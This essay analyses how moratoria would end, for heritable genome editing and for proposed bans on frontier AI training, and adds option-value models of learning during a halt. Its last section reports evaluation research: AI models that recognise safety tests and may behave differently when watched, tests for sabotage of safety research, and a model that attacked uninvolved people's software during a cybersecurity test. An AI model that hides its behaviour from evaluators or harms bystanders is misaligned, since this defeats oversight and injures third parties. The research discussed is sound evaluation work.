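Scientists who discussed heritable genome editing in 2015 recommended a halt that would end when two very different conditions were met. The editing tool CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place in an egg, sperm or embryo. It can also cut in the wrong place, delete more than intended, or change only some of an embryo's cells, which is called mosaicism. A laboratory can test a few cells from an embryo, but testing all of them would destroy it, so a clean result does not prove that the rest are unaffected.

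In December 2015 an international summit in Washington concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The organisers could not enforce this conclusion and did not specify whose consensus they meant or who would declare it. A 2025 statement against building superintelligence sets two similar conditions.

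In December 2015, Congress barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban is part of an annual spending law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept renewing it. The law sets no condition for lifting the ban, and it prevents the agency from formally assessing evidence that might justify lifting it.

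The requirement for consensus soon became weaker. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies listed criteria for clinical trials, including that the disease be serious, that there be no reasonable alternative and that follow-up cover several generations. It asked for continuing public participation but did not make consensus a precondition. A government can organise participation, but it might never get agreement on a question that involves religion, disability and parenthood. However, it can also consult people and then go ahead even if they all object.

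In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. He had met neither condition, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) reported. They included Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call for a halt to recombinant DNA experiments.

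"Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing", published in Nature in 2019, proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, in which no country would allow clinical use. Afterwards each country could decide for itself, but it would first have to announce its intention and discuss it internationally for about two years. It would then have to judge whether the medical, ethical and other considerations justified the use, and establish that its own society broadly agreed. Broad agreement did not mean unanimity or a simple majority, and national authorities would judge whether it existed.

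This design was much more workable than the 2015 one because it specified who would decide and did not give one country a permanent veto over the others. Its weakness was that an embryo edited legally in one country grows into a person who can live and have children anywhere.

BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reported that Francis Collins, then director of NIH, strongly backed the moratorium proposed in *Nature*, while other researchers disagreed. Jennifer Doudna, who had helped invent CRISPR editing, preferred strict regulation. She objected that a moratorium suggested an indefinite halt with no path to responsible use, though the proposal included both a path and a time limit.

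Governments never adopted the five-year term, which would have ended around 2024. In 2020 an international commission of scientific academies focused on the technical condition, saying that no one should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without undesired ones, which nobody could yet do. It also called for extensive public discussion before any country decided whether to allow it. The third international summit, in London in 2023, again found clinical use unacceptable because safety standards and governance were not in place, and described public debate as important and continuing.

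### The calls of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium on editing the human germline. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says the statement followed a conference in Washington that March. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of uses for which no other treatment was in prospect, and the absence of global ethical consensus. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* reports that the statement has no legal force but is meant to guide national legislatures.

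Ten years is a clear term, but no one has shown that it is long enough to resolve the safety question. Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream* quotes Bruce Levine, a former president of the society, as saying "We simply lack the tools to make it safe now". Better tools could well arrive within a decade, but evidence about effects on edited people's grandchildren would take at least two human generations, and a halt on pregnancies means that nobody is collecting it. Regulators would have to decide what results from animals and laboratory embryos were good enough, as they do for other treatments.

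Start-ups soon put pressure on the proposal. In November 2025 ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) criticised commercial efforts to normalise the practice and rejected claims that the technology was ready. The following August Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026) argued against any use for "at least the next 10 years" and called for a moratorium until robust ethical, legal and global governance frameworks exist. Counting the ten years from 2026 moves the ban's earliest end from 2035 to 2036, and further restarts or the governance requirement could extend it indefinitely.

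Others have focused on the rules or the public debate. In October 2026 the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross and her co-author Emily Packard Dawson called for enforceable international standards before clinical use, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), a statement by the organisers of another international summit, asks for deliberation that covers a wider range of questions and does not begin with the science and technology. This is a fair criticism of a process in which experts first define a safe procedure and then ask the public to approve it. But wider deliberation also makes the end of a halt harder to define, because the participants could keep adding questions.

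Britain has put both kinds of condition into practice. British law prohibited treatment using eggs or embryos with altered DNA, but scientists wanted to prevent some inherited diseases by replacing an egg's mitochondria, small structures with their own DNA. The fertility regulator commissioned several scientific reviews and a public consultation. In February 2015 the House of Commons voted to allow the technique by 382 to 128, and the regulator then licensed it case by case. Many people still objected, so there was no strong consensus, but Parliament had the authority to decide and its decision was public. The change was also narrower than allowing edits to the DNA in the cell's nucleus, which remain illegal in treatment.

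South Africa is trying to hold the public discussion before deciding whether to allow heritable genome editing. Its national research ethics council's 2024 guidelines included a section that some observers read as permitting it. The council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates asked for wider consultation. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026 considered under what circumstances, if any, the country should allow heritable editing. The dialogue began a longer consultation meant to inform new guidance.

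## Proposed bans on frontier AI training and how they would end

Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed several bans on frontier AI training or on the systems it might produce. None has taken effect. The drafters had no safe design to contrast with the dangerous one, so they had to define the danger in other ways. The proposals also differ widely in how the bans would end.

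### Two open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories, who included Elon Musk, asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Three years later, a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), quoted the letter in support of a halt on data centers rather than on training.

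Compliance would have been hard to check because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, and "powerful" could refer to either a model's training compute or its test results. The six months were a minimum. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, but did not specify what should happen if the protocols were unfinished in September 2023. The laboratories kept training. Musk founded xAI that year, and it later trained Grok 4, whose training run was the largest that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026.

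The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Under the statement, governments should keep the prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right.

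These conditions resemble those of the 2015 genome-editing summit, but they require consensus among scientists and only strong support from the public, which is easier to reach. As with the summit's conditions, nobody has the job of declaring that they have been met. The scientific condition is also hard to meet, because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave. A researcher could believe that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it.

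A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The text partly supports this reading, because it makes the two conditions necessary for lifting the ban but doesn't require governments to lift it once both are met.

Public support can at least be measured. A comment under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the letter, quotes a poll in which 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proved safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. If people's support really does depend on proof of safety, the second condition, public support, mostly follows from the first, and scientists would in effect decide when the ban ends.

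### A draft agreement with compute limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a possible treaty for a prohibition like the one in the statement.

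Their agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The drafters concede that nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model. They chose low limits because they think setting them too high would do far more damage than setting them too low.

Inspectors would enforce these limits by keeping track of AI chips. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025. In training, an H100 performs something like 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a hidden cluster of the largest permitted size could manage

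16 × (5 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

At that speed, a run would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which it needs approval, and about four years to reach the banned level. The chip limit would therefore do little to stop small unapproved runs but would make a prohibited one very slow. More efficient chips and number formats would shorten both times.

Better algorithms could still make permitted training runs more capable, so the agreement also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Governments would check on researchers through methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. The research restrictions are likely to be weaker than the limits on training, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, whereas a new algorithm may begin as an idea and a few small experiments.

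An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections. The halt would last "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges", which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. This condition is technical, like California's on nuclear waste, but less definite. California's energy commission can look up whether the federal government has approved a disposal method. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". Regulators who do not know how to align an AI system may also struggle to recognise when someone else has done it.

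The agreement allows for intermediate steps, because its members could change the compute limits while it was in force. They could raise the limits tenfold, watch what happened and lower them again, without having to declare alignment solved. The drafters also expect to need to lower the limits over time, since training with 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model every year.

### A moratorium on data centres

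Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. It would pause construction of new data centers but would not restrict AI training itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) reported that he wanted to slow AI's progress. According to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, the sponsors also said the moratorium would allow time to create strong federal guardrails.

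The bill would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. It defines one as a site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", or any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense server racks or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. Even a 20-megawatt site can run around 14,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two weeks, and the leading companies own much larger sites.

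The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective
- workers share the economic gains, and policies prevent AI from displacing them
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject a new data centre
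- new data centres receive no subsidies and create union jobs

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. This requirement is well drafted, because it leaves no room for a company to argue in court that existing laws already satisfy the list. In practice it is also the only requirement that matters, because a later Congress could end the moratorium in a single sentence and ignore the rest of the list, just as several states dropped their nuclear bans without a waste repository.

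Only the first item concerns the safety of AI models, and it requires a review without specifying what a model must do to pass. The other items would give trade unions, environmental groups and local residents a reason to defend the moratorium, which may be politically useful. But the moratorium could then continue because of a dispute about electricity prices, even after reviewers had found a reliable safety test.

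### A permanent ban joined to a temporary pause

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

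The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

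Alongside these bans, the bill would pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it publicly.

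A government could end this pause without learning anything new about whether large models are safe, as happened when officials lifted the gain-of-function pause in 2017. The bill asks the department, advised by a board of experts, to write a test that nobody has yet managed to write. If the experts could not agree on a technical standard, the department could require only plans and paperwork and let training resume, or it could wait for a better standard while the pause continued for years.

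The requirement for full staffing would also give the president considerable control. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A president with that view would have good reason to fill the department quickly with people who would write permissive rules, since leaving it empty would prolong the pause. A president who wanted the pause to last could delay appointments. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the day before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the G20 countries, including the United States, endorsed principles advising against new AI-specific regulators.

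The end of the pause might matter less than it seems, because the separate ban on precursors would still apply to any new model with one of the six traits, however good the department's rules were. A developer's best hope would then be to remove the trait. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early September, Sanders and Casar say the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. But repairing a system and breaking into one require much the same ability to find flaws in software, so developers could find it difficult to remove one use and keep the other.

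Casar has since proposed a narrower ban. In November he told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority for the next Congress. Reason quotes him as hoping that it might attract some Republican support. He said the ban would last "until we have better control on the situation", but legislators would still have to turn that aim into a specific condition for lifting it.

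### Courts and company promises

A court could also order a halt. For example, a consumer group could sue the leading AI companies in California, arguing that it is an unfair business practice to keep developing a technology that their own leaders call dangerous.

California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property, so standing could be an obstacle, as it was for the groups that challenged the asbestos rule. If the plaintiffs won an open-ended injunction, it would normally last until a judge changed or dissolved it. A company that wanted to resume training would have to persuade the judge that circumstances had changed, and the judge would have no statutory safety standard or specialised agency to rely on.

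Some companies have promised to stop voluntarily under certain conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes three of these promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 Meta wrote that it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" under broadly similar conditions. The sponsors argue that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

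The promises have conditions that weaken them. OpenAI's 2025 policy applied the halt only to capabilities that the company itself rated "critical", and only until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its original policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and dropped its firm commitment to stop unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

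The argument is reasonable, but it applied equally well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Casar objects to voluntary commitments, saying that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". If a company sets the trigger for stopping, judges whether it has reached that trigger and decides when its safeguards are good enough, it can change any of the three when stopping becomes expensive.

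### How the endings compare

| Type of ending | Proposal | What would end the halt | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Open letter, 2023 | At least six months | The laboratories, or governments if they stepped in |
| A new law | AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Laws with listed contents, one of which ends the moratorium | Congress |
| An agency's rules | Pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | A fully staffed department with clear rules | The new department, and the president who appoints its head |
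| Expert consensus | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Scientific consensus on safety, plus strong public support | Nobody named |
| A technical demonstration | Draft international agreement, 2025 | Solutions to the critical problems of alignment | Presumably the US–China council |
| A technical demonstration | Company policies, 2023 and 2025 | Adequate safeguards | The company |
| None | Ban on superintelligence in the September 2026 bill | Nothing, short of repeal | Congress |

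Three of the endings, the date, the new law and the agency's rules, are easy to verify, but none of them depends on whether the hazard has changed. The other two, consensus and a technical demonstration, do depend on the hazard, but the proposals give no procedure for establishing that they have occurred. Nobody has proposed an ending like the one NIH wrote for weakened bacteria in 1976, which set a number that any laboratory could try to meet.

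A permanent ban avoids the problem of deciding when to lift it, but only if its drafters are confident that no safe version will ever exist. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) rejects the bill partly for this reason. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. He objects to a ban that is both permanent and unilateral, but thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until there are much better ideas about regulation and alignment.

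### Which existing models the definitions would catch

Compute limits are the easiest to apply. Epoch AI had identified more than thirty models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the middle of 2025, so the September bill's pause would stop work on every leading developer's largest models. The draft agreement's limit is ten times lower and would also prohibit new training runs the size of those for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to Scher and colleagues. Anyone can download both models, and the agreement would let people keep using them but not train them again.

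The 2023 letter's test, "more powerful than GPT-4", would cover practically every model that a leading company offered in late 2026.

Definitions based on human performance are harder to apply. The sponsors' summary of 3 September defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the same day, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that roughly equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, the summary's definition would have covered Astra, which had just gone on sale.

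The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced three weeks later requires a system to beat humans, not just match them, in most domains. This helps, but the result still depends on which humans the system is compared with. A model of late 2026 can outscore an average adult on most written examinations, since few people know much about organic chemistry, contract law and Latin. It would do much worse against the best specialist in each field.

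The 2025 statement sets a higher threshold, since a superintelligence would have to outperform all humans at nearly everything, which current models do not. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) reports that in August, AI systems at Anthropic completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision. People were closely involved in the rest.

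A system that does a quarter of the work can still plausibly "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, which is one of the precursor traits listed in the bill. The share had been 1% five months earlier. Reason also cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", which is another listed trait. By their account, the bill would therefore outlaw models already in use.

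Some of the other traits could cover much weaker systems. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked, so the capacity to deceive humans, read literally, would include models that nobody regards as a step towards superintelligence. Because the bill forbids possession, a hobbyist who downloaded such a model might be breaking the law. The penalties reach 20 years in prison, and Reason objects that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer would have to guess whether a model had a trait and whether a court would consider that guess reckless.

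The sponsors may not regard all of this as a mistake. Casar said in September that AI models had become too powerful for anyone to control properly, and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. But he also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. If the bill is meant to allow some systems, it needs thresholds for its traits, such as how much a system must speed up research or help someone trying to build a weapon.

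Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who doubts that superintelligence is near, suggests that regulators target a closed loop in which AI improves itself without human involvement. He distinguishes this from handing individual tasks to AI, and argues that it would be easier to regulate than compute or superintelligence. He points out that people at AI companies still choose and connect the tasks, and Anthropic reported 0% for its highest level of automation. A ban on the closed loop would therefore not affect current models. Regulators would have difficulty deciding how much human involvement is enough, because a company could employ someone to approve every step without understanding any of them.

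### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

Critics also object that a halt would sacrifice benefits. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, an opinion piece about the data-centre bill, argues that new technology destroys some jobs but raises productivity and creates better-paid ones. Casar replies that he is excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs" and that ordinary AI systems could continue. Scher and colleagues accept the loss more openly, listing forgone benefits among the downsides of their agreement, along with damage to industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information during inspections and some risk of helping authoritarian governments. They still think the agreement is worthwhile because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

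People would lose much less from a ban if they could keep the models they have. A hospital that kept its existing model would lose only the improvements a better one might have brought, much as drivers of new cars in 1989 could manage without asbestos brakes. Under the September bill, the hospital might lose its existing model as well.

The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning, and the Washington Examiner's piece stresses that China is not slowing down. Scher and colleagues strongly support a halt but concede part of this objection. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think an agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold for perhaps a couple of years before others reached the frontier.

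Both of Sanders's bills include measures aimed at AI development abroad. The September bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use policies such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The data-centre bill would forbid the export of chips and computers for AI data centres in any country without laws comparable to those on its list. Probably no country has such a set of laws, so the rule would at first cut off nearly every country, including American allies. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, but its members had already accepted the limits they asked others to adopt. Export controls would also give foreign governments more reason to develop their own chips, which would be harder for inspectors to trace.

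Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries agree to one. The findings in the data-centre bill quote two heads of AI laboratories who have taken roughly this position. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. These statements commit the two men to little while no such agreement exists, but they narrow the dispute, since both object mainly to stopping alone.

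Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the September bill's backers, though it gives the bill little chance in a Republican Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

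## What can be learned about safe training during a halt

Many supporters of a halt on frontier training hope that researchers would use the time to work out how to train more capable models safely. If researchers succeed, the halt may do far more good than harm. If they learn nothing, the government will face the same decision later, and people will have gone without the benefits of more capable models in the meantime.

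### The value of deciding later

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it undisturbed. A government can't restore the area after building on it, so waiting keeps both choices open. Arrow and Fisher showed that if better information is coming, an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits makes building look too attractive, because it leaves out the value of being able to decide later, which is called option value. Claude Henry, a French economist, published a similar result the same year.

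Waiting can have option value even for a government with no special dislike of risk, but only if new information arrives in the meantime. If the government will know no more next year than it knows today, waiting only postpones the benefits.

Frontier training fits this theory imperfectly, because a developer can delete a model it regrets training. But deletion may come too late if thieves have copied the model, the developer has published it, or it has acted on outside computers during testing. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, for instance if a patient dies before a better model helps find a treatment.

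### A worked example

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose that training a more capable model is worth 10 units now, or 8 units after a halt because the benefits come later. There is a 3% chance that training leads to a disaster costing 200 units. Training now is therefore worth

10 − (0.03 × 200) = 4.

During a halt, researchers find out with probability *q* whether training would lead to the disaster. If they learn that it would not, training goes ahead and yields 8. If they learn that it would, nobody trains and the value is zero. If they learn nothing, training after the halt is worth 8 − 6 = 2, so it still goes ahead. The halt is therefore worth

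(*q* × 0.97 × 8) + ((1 − *q*) × 2) = 2 + 5.76*q*.

This exceeds 4 only if *q* is above about 0.35. If researchers have much less than a one-in-three chance of finding the answer, it is better to train now and accept the risk.

The required value of *q* depends heavily on how likely the disaster is.

| Probability of disaster | Value of training now | Value of a halt | *q* needed to justify a halt |
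|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 6 + 1.92*q* | None is high enough |
| 2% | 6 | 4 + 3.84*q* | 0.52 |
| 3% | 4 | 2 + 5.76*q* | 0.35 |
| 4% | 2 | 7.68*q* | 0.26 |
| 10% | −10 | 7.2*q* | Any, including zero |

If the chance of harm is 10%, training without new information is never worthwhile, because it loses 10 units now and 12 after the halt. A government that accepts these figures should keep its ban until researchers show that training is safe. If *q* is zero, the ban never ends, even though there was a 90% chance that training would have done no harm.

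Someone who puts the risk at 1% should reject a halt even if it were certain to reveal how to train safely, while someone who puts it at 10% should support one even if it would reveal nothing. For people with estimates in between, the decision depends on how likely the research is to succeed.

Researchers might also make training safer, as biologists made their experiments safer in the 1970s by using weakened bacteria. In the example, the delay subtracts 2 units, as does each percentage point of risk. If the risk starts at 3%, a halt is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than one point. If the risk starts at 10%, it has to fall below 4% before anyone should train, and the government has to know that it has fallen.

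The example also assumes that whatever researchers find out is true, but real tests make mistakes. Suppose the risk is 10% and there is a test that every safe training method passes, along with some of the dangerous ones. If half of the dangerous methods pass, the risk that remains after a pass is

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 5.3%,

which is still too high. The test has to catch at least 62.5% of the dangerous methods before a pass justifies training.

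### Learning from time and learning from use

Economists have modeled how fast a society should adopt AI while still learning about its dangers. These models cover adoption, not training, but they show how much the right pace depends on where information about the dangers comes from.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes. The best policy is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest, adopt the technology slowly at first, and speed up once a disaster looks very unlikely.

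In their numerical example there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to

(0.2 × e⁻¹) ÷ (0.2 × e⁻¹ + 0.8) ≈ 8%,

and after 40 years to about 3%. Half of the sectors that adopt the technology can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60.

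Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a technology's damage grows in proportion to its capabilities and exceeds the benefits once a disaster has happened, so a better technology should spread more slowly. Fast growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. They find that companies would move too fast because they bear only part of the damage, and that a government could improve on this by keeping the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set time.

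Acemoglu and Lensman also assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. This assumption does not fit a ban on training well, because twenty years of small-scale use without accidents is some evidence that a technology is safe, while twenty years under a ban provides no such evidence about a model that nobody has trained.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes this assumption. In his main model, harm is more likely to come to light the more widely people use AI, which he calls learning by doing. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, there is a 30% chance that it also does harm of 4 in each, and benefits in the second period count for 90% as much. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. But it also reveals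 whether AI is harmful, and if it isn't, people can go on using it:

−0.2 + (0.9 × 0.7 × 1) = 0.43.

A regulator who expects a loss in the first period should therefore still allow AI in order to learn, provided people can stop using it if it proves harmful. If they can't stop, a regulator who was initially optimistic about AI should be more cautious than one who expected to learn nothing, while a pessimistic one may still want a little early adoption to learn from it.

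Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm without anyone adopting the technology. Nobody then needs to adopt early just to learn, and if adoption is irreversible, an optimistic regulator should wait. He thinks lab learning works well for drugs and building materials, but less well where the harm depends on how people respond, as with AI in schools or on social media.

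Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he considers similar to those of earlier information technology. His argument is persuasive for harms like these, because society can survive them and correct its course. It is much weaker for the disaster in the worked example, because a regulator who learns about it only when it happens has already lost the 200 units. Supporters of a halt mostly fear disasters of this kind, so their case depends on lab learning, especially on what researchers can discover from existing models.

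### Capability tests

For frontier training, *q* is roughly the chance that researchers can develop and apply an acceptance test. Chemists could judge a new refrigerant's effect on ozone before any factory made it, but nobody can judge a model from its training recipe. Most proposed tests therefore need either a finished model or a reliable way to predict a larger model's behaviour from smaller ones.

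A capability test would have to show that a model cannot do something dangerous even when it or its user tries hard. Evaluators therefore need tasks that are difficult enough for the model to fail. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not use these tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need to develop more hard ones. It still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment also relied on the trend across earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

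During a halt, people could write harder tasks while the models stayed the same, and use them to measure more precisely what existing models can do. But if a model proved to have dangerous abilities, a regulator would still need evidence about how it behaves.

### Behaviour tests and models that suspect a test

A behaviour test puts a model in a situation where it could do harm and records what it does. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute simulates a model's work inside an AI company and checks whether the model sabotages safety research. The institute has run these tests on several Anthropic models, some of them before release.

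To serve as an acceptance test, this method would have to show how a model acts when it believes the consequences are real. The main obstacle is evaluation awareness, which AISI defines as models recognising a test and changing their behaviour as a result. Driving examiners have the same difficulty, but they know that most drivers can't keep up an act for years, and testers don't know that about models.

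In one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

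The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. The two percentages come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend. The think tank concludes that testing before release is still necessary but cannot be the main safeguard, and that developers should rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring their use and seeking authorisation repeatedly.

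If a model behaves well when it suspects it is being tested, evaluators can't tell whether it would have done the same without the suspicion. In the worked example, a dangerous model that notices the test and behaves well counts as a missed detection, and a test that misses more than 37.5% of dangerous models can't justify training.

Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, even when a model seems to think the situation is artificial. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly,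 it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models and recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

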